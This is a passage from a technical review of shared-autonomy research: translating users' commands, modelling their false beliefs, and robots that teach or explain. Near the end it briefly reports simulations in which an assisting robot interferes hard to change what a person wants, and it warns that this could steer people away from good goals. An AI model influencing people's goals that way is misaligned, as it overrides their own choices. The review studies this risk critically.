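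So with plain squared distance, the person's key has no effect while the dot is moving. When the dot is at rest, the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. If it always picks the first key on its list, the dot creeps in one direction whatever the person wants.

If the program breaks ties in favour of the key the person pressed, the result is much better. The person presses right, and the dot picks up a velocity of 0.01. They press right again, and the system brakes, so the dot stops at 0.31, one step later than the person expected. The dot continues to move 0.01 every two steps and reaches the target at 0.55 after 50 steps. Without help, the same person crossed the target twice and left the square.

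Looking further ahead is another possible fix. After holding down the right key for three steps, the person expects the dot to be at 0.33. The right key really would take it there, while the left key would take it to 0.27, so the system can choose the right key when the dot starts at rest. But if the system repeats the comparison one step later, with the dot at 0.30 and moving right at 0.01, all four keys tie again.

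### Results for simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested translation with the simulated users from their estimation experiments, on the grid and with the point mass. They report that it helped the users in both environments, but they give the success rates only in plots.

The grid is the easiest possible setting for the translation rule because there is always a key that does exactly what a confused user expects from the one they press. If the program estimates the user's beliefs correctly, every press moves the user as they intend. Success on the grid is therefore mainly evidence that the program estimated those beliefs well enough.

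The point mass is a harder test because a dot at rest has no matching key. If the team used squared distance there, the success must have depended on how the program handled ties. Anyone repeating the experiment from the paper's formula alone would have to choose a way to break ties or a different measure.

With the action-intent prior, when the system has a confident estimate of the action the user intends, it can execute that action without any matching. But the prior cannot represent a user who forgets inertia, so it does not help in the case where matching is hard.

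### What the system no longer needs to know

Earlier systems for shared autonomy need either a description of the task or feedback from the user about how well things are going. A translating system has no list of goals, such as the bites of food in the feeding experiment. It needs rewards beforehand to estimate the user's beliefs, but not while it is assisting.

The system can therefore help with tasks that nobody anticipated. The driver in the first example could park, follow another vehicle or go in circles, and the system would still halve every push. Reddy's team mention prosthetic limbs as a possible use, because it is hard to specify everything the wearer will want to do.

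A translating system also helps from the first command, because it does not have to wait until it is confident about the user's goal. It needs little computation at each step. In Lunar Lander, where the player has six possible actions, it makes one prediction of what the player expects and six of what the game would do, one for each action.

One NeurIPS 2018 reviewer knew of no earlier work that used an internal model to correct a user's actions, and thought the idea could be useful for operating robots remotely.

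### Is the next state what the user meant?

The system doesn't need to know the user's goal because Reddy and colleagues define intent as the next state the user wants. The method therefore follows the user's plan, including its faults. In the earlier example, the person at 0.51 believes pressing right is better but still presses left 14% of the time. A translating system treats those slips as intended and carries them out, while a system that had inferred the target could ignore them.

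The definition also fits poorly with that of the intended action, which is the action an informed user would have chosen. On the grid with mixed-up keys, this is the same as the action that produces the expected next state, but for the dot the two differ. Someone who understood inertia would press right five times and then left five times, and the dot would stop at exactly 0.55 after ten steps. Someone who forgets inertia expects the dot to move 0.01 per step and to need 25 steps. Perfect translation would therefore take 25 steps, even if some key could produce each state they expect. The dot would behave as the person imagines, which is easier for them to control but slower than what an informed person would do.

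The machine can also be weaker than the user thinks. Suppose the driver expects the speed to rise by as much as they push the vehicle's lever, but it really rises by half that, and the lever cannot move past 1.0. If the driver pushes by 0.4, the system can push by 0.8 to produce the expected rise. If the driver pushes by 0.8, the system would need to push by 1.6. It can only push by 1.0, so the speed rises by 0.5 instead of 0.8. Had the driver known about this limit, they might have started accelerating earlier or chosen another route. The rule makes no such changes, because it corrects each step separately.

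### How a wrong estimate does harm

Translation replaces the user's command whether or not the command was a mistake, so a wrong estimate of the user's beliefs can make a correct command wrong. For example, a second driver who knows exactly how the lever works might take over the vehicle. The vehicle is moving towards a wall at 1.0, and the driver pulls the lever back by 0.5, which would stop it. The system still uses its estimate of the first driver's beliefs, so it interprets the pull as an attempt to reduce the speed by only 0.5. It executes a pull of 0.25, and the vehicle continues towards the wall at 0.5.

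We can work out how large such errors are in general. Let *g* be the speed that a push of 1 really adds, *b* the speed the driver believes it adds, and *b̂* the system's estimate of that belief. A driver who wants to change the speed by Δ pushes by Δ/*b*. The system takes this to mean a change of *b̂*Δ/*b* and chooses the push that really produces it. The results are

$$\text{with translation: } \frac{\hat b}{b}\,\Delta \qquad\qquad \text{without translation: } \frac{g}{b}\,\Delta$$

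The real strength of the lever cancels out of the first expression because the system corrects for it, leaving the error in the estimate. Translation therefore brings the result closer to what the driver wants only if the estimate is closer to the driver's belief than the real dynamics are. The table shows three drivers of the same vehicle, with *g* = 2 and a system that assumes *b̂* = 1.

| What the driver believes a push of 1 adds | Change in speed without translation | Change in speed with translation |
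|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times what they want | exactly what they want |
| 1.5 | 1.33 times | 0.67 times |
| 2 (correct) | exactly what they want | 0.5 times |

Translation replaces the overshoot of the driver in the middle row with an undershoot of the same size. Any incorrect estimate makes things worse for the driver in the last row. The same driver could move down the table by getting used to the vehicle while the system keeps its old estimate.

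With keys, each error is a whole move in the wrong direction. If the system wrongly infers that a user thinks the left key means down, it will move them down every time they correctly press left. A second NIPS reviewer asked for the paper to be clearer about the limits of assuming that people act optimally on a model that may be completely wrong. Those limits matter here because the system uses this assumption to estimate what the user believes. If it infers a belief from hurried slips, it will translate the user's later, careful presses according to that belief.

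A system could reduce the risk by keeping a range of possible beliefs, as the slower version of the method by Benac and colleagues does for dynamics, and correcting a command only when all of those beliefs imply roughly the same correction. For example, if the range for the second driver ran from 1 to 2, the possible corrections to the pull of 0.5 would run from halving it to leaving it unchanged, so the system would leave the command as it is and let the driver stop the vehicle. However, the first driver, who does need help, would get none until the range had narrowed.

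## Other explanations: noise, limited planning and unspecified bias

Command translation does harm when a system infers a belief from key presses that had some other cause. A person might press the wrong key because their hand is unsteady, they decided too late, or they plan in an odd way unrelated to the controls. Researchers have built methods for each of these causes. Some need far less data than inverse soft Q-learning, and others assume less about the cause of the user's errors.

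### Treating bad commands as noise

The simplest alternative keeps the real dynamics in the model and adjusts only β, the number that sets how consistently a person picks the better action. Many programs use a β of 1 or a value chosen by rule of thumb. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) instead fitted β to the person in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Like Reddy's team, they used tasks whose rewards were given to the program. They needed only 20 demonstrations, five on each of four tasks, to fit this one number, compared with 49,000 for the eight coefficients of the point mass.

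In their simulations, a person moves around a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares, and the program infers how much the person likes each colour. Fitting β helped most when the simulated person was less reliable than the default value implied. Suppose someone mistakenly makes a choice worth 2 less than the best one. Under the person's true reward function, the Boltzmann rule gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−2β), which is 14% at β = 1 and 0.005% at β = 5. A program that assumes β = 5 will therefore nearly rule out the true reward function after one mistake.

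In the simulations, setting β too low did much less damage than setting it too high. Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that any β works if the person acts perfectly, but it omits the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, which also depends on the reward function. The simulations are better evidence for their advice to guess low when in doubt.

A fitted β can also make up for some errors that are not random. One simulated person was short-sighted and also paid too much attention to the most intense moments. Ghosal's team measured regret, which is 0 if the inferred rewards lead to behaviour as good as the true rewards would, and 1 if that behaviour is no better than random moves. Fitting β cut regret from 0.37 to 0.11, and a program given the exact biases reached 0.05.

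Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who steered with arrow keys at six steps per second and kept sliding in their last direction if they pressed nothing. Fitting β improved what the program learned from these demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no clear difference when the program learned from people's comparisons of two finished paths (p = 0.34), which had no time limit and were almost perfect. The players had read how the controls worked and could practise freely, so haste seems a more likely cause of their mistakes than a false belief. But their better performance at comparing doesn't rule out false beliefs. As the researchers point out, someone judging a finished path doesn't need to predict what a command will do, so a person with false beliefs about the controls would also compare well and steer badly.

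### A simulated user with false beliefs

One of their simulated users did have a false transition model. This user was optimistic or pessimistic, and thought an outcome more or less likely depending on how much they would like it:

$$\tilde{P}(s'|s,a) \propto P(s'|s,a)\,\exp\bigl(\tau\,(r(s,a)+\gamma V(s'))\bigr)$$

Positive τ means optimism and negative τ means pessimism. For example, a move might have a 10% chance of slipping onto a square whose discounted value is 0.2 higher than the intended square's. A user with τ = 10 thinks the chance of this slip is 45%.

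For this user, fitting β gave no improvement over leaving it at 1, and regret grew as τ moved away from zero in either direction. The fitted β also varied widely between reward functions, so a value calibrated on some tasks did not suit others. At the most extreme settings, no reward function combined with noise came close to the user's behaviour, and all candidates fitted about equally badly.

This result supports modelling beliefs, but not inverse soft Q-learning specifically. The optimist's beliefs depend on what they want, so they change with every task, whereas Reddy's algorithm fits a single *T* to all tasks. The formula also can't describe someone who forgets inertia, because it only reweights outcomes that can really happen, and the dot never stops immediately when the person releases the key.

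### Why noise cannot describe a consistent error

The driver from the previous section shows the problem with simpler numbers. To go from 2.0 to 2.5, the driver pushes by 0.5, although 0.25 would be enough. Suppose there are five possible pushes, the value of each is minus the square of how far it misses 2.5, and the program knows the target. A β of about 1.8 then fits this driver best and gives the following predictions.

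| Push | Speed it really produces | Predicted by the best-fitting noise model | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.5 | 6.4% | never |
| 0 | 2.0 | 24.5% | never |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 38.3% | never |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 24.5% | always |
| 0.75 | 3.5 | 6.4% | never |

The correct push is still the most likely under the noise model, although the driver never makes it. Pushing too hard is only as likely as not pushing at all, because both miss by 0.5. Raising β makes the correct push even more likely, and lowering it spreads the probability over pushes the driver never tries. Under this model, the probability of pushing too hard ten times in a row is about one in 1.3 million. A model in which the driver believes the lever is half as strong can bring that probability as close to 100% as we like.

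Even so, treating the driver's errors as noise may be good enough for finding out what the driver wants. After reaching 3.0, the driver pulls back by 0.5, which returns the vehicle to 2.0, then pushes again, and so on indefinitely. The misses fall equally on both sides of 2.5, so a program that treats them as noise will infer the correct target, and could take the vehicle there itself. The program will infer the wrong target if the driver gets only one push per attempt, always starting from 2.0. Every attempt then ends at 3.0, and because the error is the same each time, it doesn't average out as random errors would, and each new attempt makes the program more confident that 3.0 is the target.

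Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives noise more structure by letting β vary with the state, so a program could represent a driver who is careful when slow and erratic when fast. But the correct push would still be the most likely one in each state, so the model would fit the driver in the table no better.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) make a larger change in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. They assume that a person has a whole policy, a way of acting in every state, and that better policies are more probable. A few pushes of 0.5 then make further pushes of 0.5 more probable, because they are evidence of a policy with that habit. The program learns this within a single episode, and Laidlaw and Dragan report that it predicts people as well as models trained by imitation on far more human data. If a driver always pushes too hard, the program could predict the next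 push without modeling the cause. An estimate of the driver's belief would also let it predict that a driver who wants to gain 1.0 will push by 1.0, even if it has never seen them try.

### Knowing the controls but acting too late

A person can know exactly how a machine responds and still give the same commands as someone who doesn't. Suppose someone who understands inertia steers the dot from 0.30 to 0.55 but reacts late, always pressing the key that would have been right for the dot's position and speed three steps earlier. At six steps per second, the pace of Ghosal's game, the delay is half a second.

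The late person presses right eight times before starting to brake, instead of five. The person who forgets inertia also presses right eight times, so the dot overshoots and comes back in the same way. The late person presses left 17 times before braking again, while the person who forgets inertia presses left 18 times. Their first 25 presses are identical, so a program that has seen only those cannot distinguish a delay from a false belief. After that, the late person's dot turns round at 0.13, and the other one leaves the square.

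Slowing the game down would distinguish the two people much sooner. At two steps per second, a delay of half a second is only one step, so the late person presses right six times and the dot turns round at 0.66. The person who forgets inertia still presses right eight times. A version of this ambiguity arises in Lunar Lander, where Reddy's team use game speed as one of the settings that describe a player's beliefs. A player with slow reactions could look like one who thinks the game runs more slowly than it does.

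Limited planning can cause an overshoot even without any delay. A person who understands inertia but looks only two steps ahead, and tries to be as near the target as possible by then, also presses right six times and overshoots to 0.66. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) similarly simulate limited thinking as a person who plans over a short horizon and never notices rewards beyond it.

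A simpler shortcut is to press whichever key points towards the target. Someone who knows that the dot will coast might still do this because working out when to brake is too much effort. They would then give the same commands in every state as the person who forgets inertia, so no number of recorded presses could distinguish the two. Asking them where the dot will stop if they let go might distinguish them, as might giving them time to think before each press. Telling them about inertia should also help the person who has forgotten it more than the one who already knows.

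### Learning how the person plans

Since people may have any of these faults, or several at once, a designer who has to assume one in advance will often choose the wrong one. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work. But a program that allows only for noise can't distinguish this from the opposite explanation, that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

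Their alternative is to learn the person's planning process from data. They train a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy, and adjust it until its policies match the person's. The network is a value iteration network, whose layers imitate repeated use of the Bellman equation. To infer what the person wants in a new task, the program keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward function until the network's policy matches what the person does.

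Any behaviour is consistent with any reward function if there are no limits on how the planner can work, so the method needs some information or assumption about how people plan. One version first trains on tasks with known rewards. The other works without known rewards and starts from a network trained to copy optimal behaviour, on the assumption that people are not far from optimal. Without that starting point, the second version recovered only about 3% of the available reward.

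Shah and colleagues tested the method on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids. The version with known rewards trained on 7,000 policies, each giving the person's choices in every square, and then inferred the rewards for 1,000 more. They compared it with the same network trained to imitate either optimal or Boltzmann-rational people, and with an exact planning calculation that assumed the person was close to optimal. The table shows the reward obtained by acting on the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The overconfident person overestimates the probability of each move's most likely result, and the underconfident person underestimates it.

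| Simulated person | Learned planner, known rewards | Network assuming Boltzmann | Network assuming optimal | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 82.1 | 70.7 | 87.5 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 86.7 | 74.7 | 88.0 | 98.9 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 79.2 | 84.1 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Underconfident, with noise | 91.2 | 91.3 | 86.7 | 92.1 |
| Gives in to nearby temptations, with noise | 98.5 | 77.3 | 52.8 | 47.7 |
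| Average of all 12 types | 89.5 | 79.7 | 67.0 | 71.9 |

The learned planner had the best average and did especially well with people who give in to temptation. But in the first four rows, where the person has false beliefs about the dynamics, it never beat the better of the two fixed assumptions. For people without noise, the exact calculation did better still, although it did not account for their bias. Shah and colleagues conclude that replacing exact planning with a network hurts performance more than learning the bias improves it.

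The test was also lenient about false beliefs. Shah's team suspect that a program can score well just by finding the best square, which even a person who misjudges the odds usually reaches eventually. An overconfident person still knows which way each key moves them, so these rows provide little evidence about someone who is wrong about the controls.

A learned planner could in principle represent such a false belief, because the network learns its own transition probabilities. But nothing in the training separates those probabilities from the person's other quirks. The output is also a reward function for a robot to pursue by itself, whereas translating a user's commands requires an estimate of what the user expects those commands to do.

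### Going directly from behaviour to reward

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, also do without a planner. They collect examples of behaviour on tasks with known rewards and train a network to predict the reward of any state from the behaviour. The network first condenses several recordings of a person into a short numerical summary of the task, then uses it to score states. The recordings need to show what happened but not the person's commands. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predictions become as good as the behaviour allows, provided that people behave the same way in training and in use.

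They tested this on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with rewards. In one test, the arm gestured towards where an object should go without picking it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

The method also did much better with consistently wrong demonstrations than with very noisy ones, as long as different goals still produced different behaviour. In some of the former, the arm reached for a point systematically displaced from the real goal. A noise model fails on the driver who always pushes twice as hard as needed, but this method handles that driver easily because the network only has to learn to halve the change in speed. On the grid tasks from Shah's team, where the method received complete policies,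 it matched or beat their learned planner for every type of simulated person.

The method needs a lot of labelled data. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each, the robot covered 50% of the distance when it only had to reach a point, and 2% when it had to pick up an object and place it. With the full data set, it covered 93% and 78%. The robot also has to practise with the inferred rewards, for 5 to 10 million steps in these tests, so unlike translation, the method can't help with a person's first command. All the demonstrators were programs, so the tests don't show how many tasks a real person would have to complete.

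The method also makes a different prediction from the false-belief account when the machine changes. Suppose the network has learned to halve the driver's changes in speed, and the driver moves to a vehicle whose lever is as strong as they think. They push by 0.5 and gain 0.5, as they wanted. The network still halves this and infers that they wanted 0.25. A program that had estimated the driver's belief and knew the new vehicle's real dynamics would leave the push unchanged. This advantage disappears if the driver forms a new belief about the new vehicle, and Schwarzer and colleagues would then need new training data too.

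### Estimating limited reasoning during use

Except for Laidlaw and Dragan's, the methods so far learn about the person beforehand or from complete recordings. The shared-control system in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (September 2026) updates its estimate many times a minute and needs no recordings of people. Its designers compute five candidate strategies in advance. In the first, the person plans as if the robot did nothing. The designers then compute the robot's best response to that person, a more thoughtful person's best response to that robot, and so on.

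During use, the system predicts how the machine would have moved under each strategy over the last fraction of a second, and gives more probability to the strategies whose predicted motion is closest to the actual motion. The robot then chooses its next action to suit the whole mixture of strategies. The system needs the real dynamics, the full state of the machine, and a known, fixed goal.

In a test on a standard control problem, the estimate of one simulated person's mixture of strategies became almost exact within 8 seconds, with its KL divergence from the truth falling from 0.471 to 0.002. Estimation was slower with a robot arm, where the divergence for the same type of person was still 0.476 after a minute. The robot's method of responding to the estimated mixture reduced the penalty in its objective by 40% and 28% compared with two other methods, although the simulated person had to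 work slightly harder. Both of those methods used the same kind of estimate, so the comparison doesn't show that estimating the person's reasoning helps. The simulated people also drew their actions from the same five strategies that the system considers, and it can't identify behaviour outside that list.

In the simplest of those strategies, limited reasoning and false belief turn out to be the same thing. With *u*ₕ and *u*ᵣ for the commands of the human and the robot, the real machine and the person's model of it are

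$$\text{real: } \dot{x} = f(x) + g_h(x)\,u_h + g_r(x)\,u_r \qquad\qquad \text{believed: } \dot{x} = f(x) + g_h(x)\,u_h$$

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, *f* describes how the machine moves without commands, and *g*ₕ and *g*ᵣ set the effect of each command. The person has left out the robot's part, so their believed dynamics are wrong. A driver who understands the lever perfectly but forgets about an assistant that adds an equal push will gain twice the speed they want, just like the driver who misjudges the lever. If the assistant is switched off, the first driver's error disappears and the second driver's remains.

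## Correcting the user's beliefs instead of the commands

If each push of a lever changes the speed twice as much as drivers expect, most would probably learn to push less after a few surprises. Some researchers therefore want machines to track people's beliefs as they change, or correct mistaken ones, rather than work around them.

This is also an objection to command translation, which makes the machine do what the user expects and so removes the surprises. Suppose the driver thinks that a push of 1 adds 1 to the speed, when it really adds 2. After every push, they move this belief, *b*, halfway towards the effect they observed, *o*:

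$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(o_t - b_t)$$

The driver wants to gain 0.5, so they push by 0.5. What they learn depends on what the system does with that push.

| What the system does | Rise in speed | Observed effect of a push of 1 | Driver's next belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the push alone | 1.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Translates it to 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Exaggerates it to 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 (correct) |

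If the system translates the driver's commands, the driver never learns how strong the lever is. This does no harm while the system is running, because the driver is right about how the vehicle and the system behave together. If the system fails, the driver overshoots as badly as on the first day.

A driver who starts with a correct belief would also adapt. If the system wrongly halves their pushes, they will come to believe that the lever is half as strong as it is, and the translation will then suit them because of this false belief.

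Reddy and colleagues assume beliefs stay fixed, but they have practised users in mind, for whom the objection matters less. Their 12 players felt they learned more with translation. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated "I improved over time" at 5.83 with help and 3.08 without it, and their intuitive understanding of the game's physics at 6.00 with help and 4.58 without it. But the physics they felt they understood may have been the assisted game's. The study compared success and crash rates with and without help, so it doesn't show how well people would have played after the help stopped.

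### Whether assistance gets in the way of learning

Better evidence comes from experiments that test people after removing the help. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had 60 people drive in a simulator, half of them racing around a track and half parking between two cars. Everyone drove without help, practised in one of three ways, then drove without help again. One group practised alone. A second practised with blended control, in which an expert program supplied 80% of each command and the driver 20%. The third used the researchers' own method, which steers people towards situations they could learn from.

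The method estimates how much a person could learn in a state, *s*, by comparing the rewards people get from there with and without help:

$$\phi(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{start at } s, \text{ with help}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{start at } s, \text{ without help}]$$

If the two are similar, the state is either too easy or too hard to teach much. The planner looks for movements that do well at the task and pass through states with a high φ, and the algorithm reduces its help in those states. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025) takes a related approach, using shared autonomy to estimate which subskills a learner would gain most from practising.

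In the racing task, the new method improved unassisted lap times about five times as much as blended control did. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions while practising. Their smoothness and similarity to an expert's driving also improved less than in the new method's group. In the parking task, the new method's advantage over blended control was clearest when the car started at an angle people had not practised, where the gain was over seven times as large.

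These results and the drivers' comments fit Srivastava and colleagues' worry that people who get help may credit their own wrong input for a good outcome. After parking practice alone, people mainly said they had learned how sensitive the steering wheel was, which is knowledge of the dynamics. Those who used the new method more often described strategies, such as where to turn the wheel.

But each group had only ten people, who practised for two laps or four parking attempts. The experiment also supports the objection to translation only indirectly, because it tested blended control. In a blended car, the same turn of the wheel can have different results depending on what the expert program is doing, whereas a translated machine responds consistently, so its user can at least learn how the combination works.

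There is also evidence that people can learn while a machine protects them. *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (2019) compared people who operated a system alone from the start with people who first practised under shared control. The second group's practice carried over when the help stopped, while in one environment nobody in the first group succeeded even once. However, the second group had practised more by the time they worked alone, so the comparison shows that assisted practice is better than no practice, but not whether it is as good as the same amount of practice alone.

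### A robot that models how people learn

Srivastava's planner doesn't represent what the person believes. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, do represent it, and they let it change at every step. In their model, the belief θ depends on where the person started and everything they have seen and done:

$$\theta^{t+1} = f(\theta^0,\; x^0,\dots,x^{t+1},\; u^0,\dots,u^t)$$

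Here *x* is the machine's state, *u* is the person's command and *f* is the rule by which the person learns. The program looks for the *f* and the starting belief θ⁰ that make the recorded commands most probable, assuming that people act nearly optimally given their beliefs at the time. This does not require data on what the person actually believed.

The difficulty is the amount of calculation. For each candidate, inverse soft Q-learning has to work out how a person would act under one set of beliefs. If beliefs change at every step, the program has to solve this problem again for each step, and repeat all of those calculations whenever it adjusts *f*.

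Tian's team avoid this with a linear-quadratic approximation. They assume that the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the command, and that the person pays a penalty for the squared distance from the goal and the squared effort. The best command then has a formula. For the driver, let *x* be the difference between the present speed and the target, and let a push *u* change it to *x* + *bu*. If the driver's penalty at each step is *x*² + 2*u*², the best push is

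$$u^{*} = -\frac{bP}{2+b^2P}\,x, \qquad \text{where } P>0 \text{ solves } b^2P^2 = 2 + b^2P$$

and *P* is the total future penalty of starting with an error of 1. A driver who thinks a push of 1 adds 1 has *P* = 2, and pushes by 0.5 when the speed is 1.0 too low. One who thinks it adds 2 has *P* ≈ 1.37 and pushes by 0.37. Both correct the speed over several pushes because effort is costly. If a driver's pushes for the same error shrink from 0.5 to 0.37 during a session, the program can infer that their belief has moved from 1 to 2, without solving a new planning problem each time.

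The approximation can represent some important mistakes. For example, it can represent a user who forgets that the dot has inertia just by replacing a 1 with a 0 in the weighted sum. But the approximation can't represent a collision or a landing, where the rule of motion changes abruptly. Srivastava and colleagues count linear-quadratic models of students among the strong assumptions they wanted to avoid.

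Tian and colleagues implement *f* as a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It takes the sequence of states, commands and results and outputs the next belief. This lets the program find a learning rule that the researchers did not think of, but the transformer needs a lot of data and must be retrained for each kind of task.

### Planning to teach

With a model of learning, a robot can plan its own actions as lessons. It treats the person's belief as part of the state, alongside the position of the machine, and predicts how each action will change both. Tian's team give the robot the reward

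$$r = -\lVert \theta - \theta^{*} \rVert^2 - \lVert u_{\text{executed}} - u_{\text{person}} \rVert^2$$

where θ* is the truth about the machine. The first term penalises false beliefs and the second penalises interference. The machine executes the average of the person's command and the robot's.

The exaggerated push in the table shows why interference can help. It moves the driver's belief from 1 to the correct value of 2, instead of only to 1.5. But if the robot exaggerates the next push by the same factor, the belief will move past the truth to 2.5, so the robot has to predict when to stop. In this example, exaggeration also makes the total error larger, even though the driver learns faster. The exaggerated push misses the driver's target by 1.0, while a driver left alone would miss by about 0.8 in total over all the pushes it takes to learn.

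Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people who had to keep a lunar lander upright or guide a robot arm with a motor that always lagged in one direction. From 50 demonstrations in each environment, the program learned to predict the simulated people's beliefs. A robot that used these predictions corrected the beliefs almost as quickly as one that knew the true learning rule, and faster than the simulated people learned by themselves. It stopped interfering once the person understood the machine, except with a simulated arm operator who ignored small discrepancies and needed continued prompting.

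The comparison with learning alone is less informative than it looks. The simulated people adjusted their beliefs so that the commands the machine executed would seem more sensible, as if they were watching an expert. As written, this update rule doesn't compare the movement they expected with the movement they saw. Someone working alone would see only their own commands, which carry almost no information about the real machine, so the simulation's design largely determined that this group would learn slowly.

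In two further simulations, the robot changed what people wanted. One person wanted to put an object in a tray that was too full, and another wanted to reach for a cup along a path that often led to failed grasps. The robot's reward covered only the task and interference, yet the robot pushed hard at the start to change the person's mind because that saved effort later. Tian's team assumed that the robot knew which goal was right. If the robot were wrong, the same planning would lead it to steer a person away from a good goal.

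### The test with a real arm

The study with real people used a robot arm with seven joints. Participants moved its hand around four goals, arranged in a diamond on a table, by pointing an index finger in front of a webcam. Software added a steady drift in one of two directions, so the arm behaved like two unfamiliar robots. Twelve people controlled the arm without help to provide data for the learning model. Ten others then took part in the test.

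Each of the ten people used one version of the arm with teaching and the other without, in varying order. Before each condition, they used the ordinary arm for a round to reset their expectations, and then made three attempts of about a minute. At first, the teaching robot made the arm drift further off course than it would have by itself. People then followed the diamond more closely than they did without teaching.

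Tian's team couldn't observe beliefs, so they measured the squared distance between each person's command and the best command for the real arm. Teaching reduced this distance significantly (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). The evidence that this effect changed between the first and second halves of the interaction was weak (p = 0.098).

The measure excludes the robot's contribution, which makes the result more convincing than a comparison of finished paths would have been. But people can give better commands without understanding the machine better. They may have learned to compensate for the drift by feel, or the exaggeration may have brought the arm to positions where the right direction was more obvious. The study also didn't test people later on the same drifting arm without the teaching, so it can't show that the improvement lasted.

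Participants didn't report improving more with teaching (p = 0.689) or understanding the arm's physics better (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to notice a benefit. Alternatively, people may be able to improve the rule they act on without being able to describe it, which would make questionnaires a poor test of believed dynamics.

Tian's team also points out a risk for people whose errors have other causes. If someone plans badly, for example by looking only a short way ahead, the transformer will represent this as a false belief. The robot may then try to correct a belief the person never had, which could influence them in unintended ways.

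### Explaining instead of demonstrating

A machine can also correct a person's belief by explaining the mistake to them. Planning researchers call such explanations model reconciliation, because they point out the differences between the machine's model and the person's. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm, which people with severe motor impairments can use for everyday tasks.

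When the user asks why the robot can't do something, such as grasp a greenish cup, a language model compares the question with the robot's records. It checks whether the records include this kind of object, whether the robot can already do the action, whether it has located such an object in the room, and whether some condition is blocking the action. The robot gives the first mismatch as the explanation. For example, it might answer that it can't pour because it isn't holding a bottle.

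The user can also disagree with the robot. If the robot explains that it can't open the microwave because the door is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system will change its record. Command translation and Tian's teaching robot both assume that the machine is right about the real dynamics, but in a kitchen the user often knows better, because a camera can miss a cup behind a box.

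Besch and colleagues tested three parts of the system on 40 simulated conversations and ran each one three times. The system's answers were correct in 100% of cases where the robot had not located an object and in 78.79% of cases where a condition was blocking the action. Its suggestions for recovering after the robot failed to locate an object were correct in 78.12% of cases. Many of the mistakes about conditions came from obscure names in the robot's records, such as a cabinet listed under its product name. Adding a dictionary raised the score for conditions to 92.42%. The answers were marked by one of the researchers and by the same language model that produced them. No users took part, so the tests don't show whether explanations change what people believe or do.

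These explanations also deal with facts that can be stated in a sentence. A person can accept that a microwave is closed and act on it immediately. But telling someone about inertia might not change how they press keys, because what people say or draw about motion often differs from what they do. For example, the students who drew wrong paths for a falling ball could still catch it.

### Measuring the mismatch

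Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, turned the gap between a person's expectation and the result into a score that the person could see. They asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by showing it three coloured shapes at a time. The beliefs in question were about how the robot learns, not about controls. Before each lesson, people wrote what they meant to teach in at most ten words, and a language model matched this to a list of concepts. The score for a lesson was

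$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{concepts the robot learned that the person meant to teach}}{\text{all concepts the robot learned}}$$

or 1 if the robot learned nothing. Someone who showed three small shapes and wrote that they were teaching "large" would also get 1. Feedback based only on performance would have praised this lesson, because the robot did learn something.

People who saw feedback based on the score taught more, averaging 10.52 out of 13, compared with 9.54 for those who saw feedback on whether the robot had learned anything and 8.88 for those who saw neither. The difference between the first two groups was only just significant in a one-sided test (t(98) = 1.66); a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The score-based feedback also didn't make people feel that they understood the robot. They rated whether they had a correct mental model of it at an average of 2.06 on a scale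 from 1 to 5, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups.

Richter and colleagues argue that understanding improved because the first group taught concepts faster. But the feedback may have discouraged people from repeating lessons that had gone wrong. As in the robot arm study, people performed better but did not report understanding more, and neither experiment measured beliefs in a way that could show why.

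### Deciding when to step in

Correcting every false belief would be tiresome, since many never matter. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a household robot should stay silent unless a false belief is stopping someone from doing what they want. In one simulated scene, a man doesn't know that an apple is in the refrigerator. The robot does nothing while he is busy with something else. When he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot fetches it.

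The MindClaw system keeps one table of where objects are and another of where each person thinks they are. It then judges whether any difference is blocking the person's task. It stepped in at the right time in 35.71% of the episodes where someone needed help (the paper's abstract gives 36.63%), and stayed silent in 99.90% of the episodes where nobody did. The second number is easy to achieve, because a robot that never acts would score 100%, as one of the models in the comparison did.

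The robot completed the task in 14.36% of episodes, compared with 3.80% for the best general-purpose model. Without the table of beliefs, it completed none. So tracking beliefs helped, but the system is far from reliable even in a simulator. The beliefs also concern where things are, which is simpler than how a machine responds.

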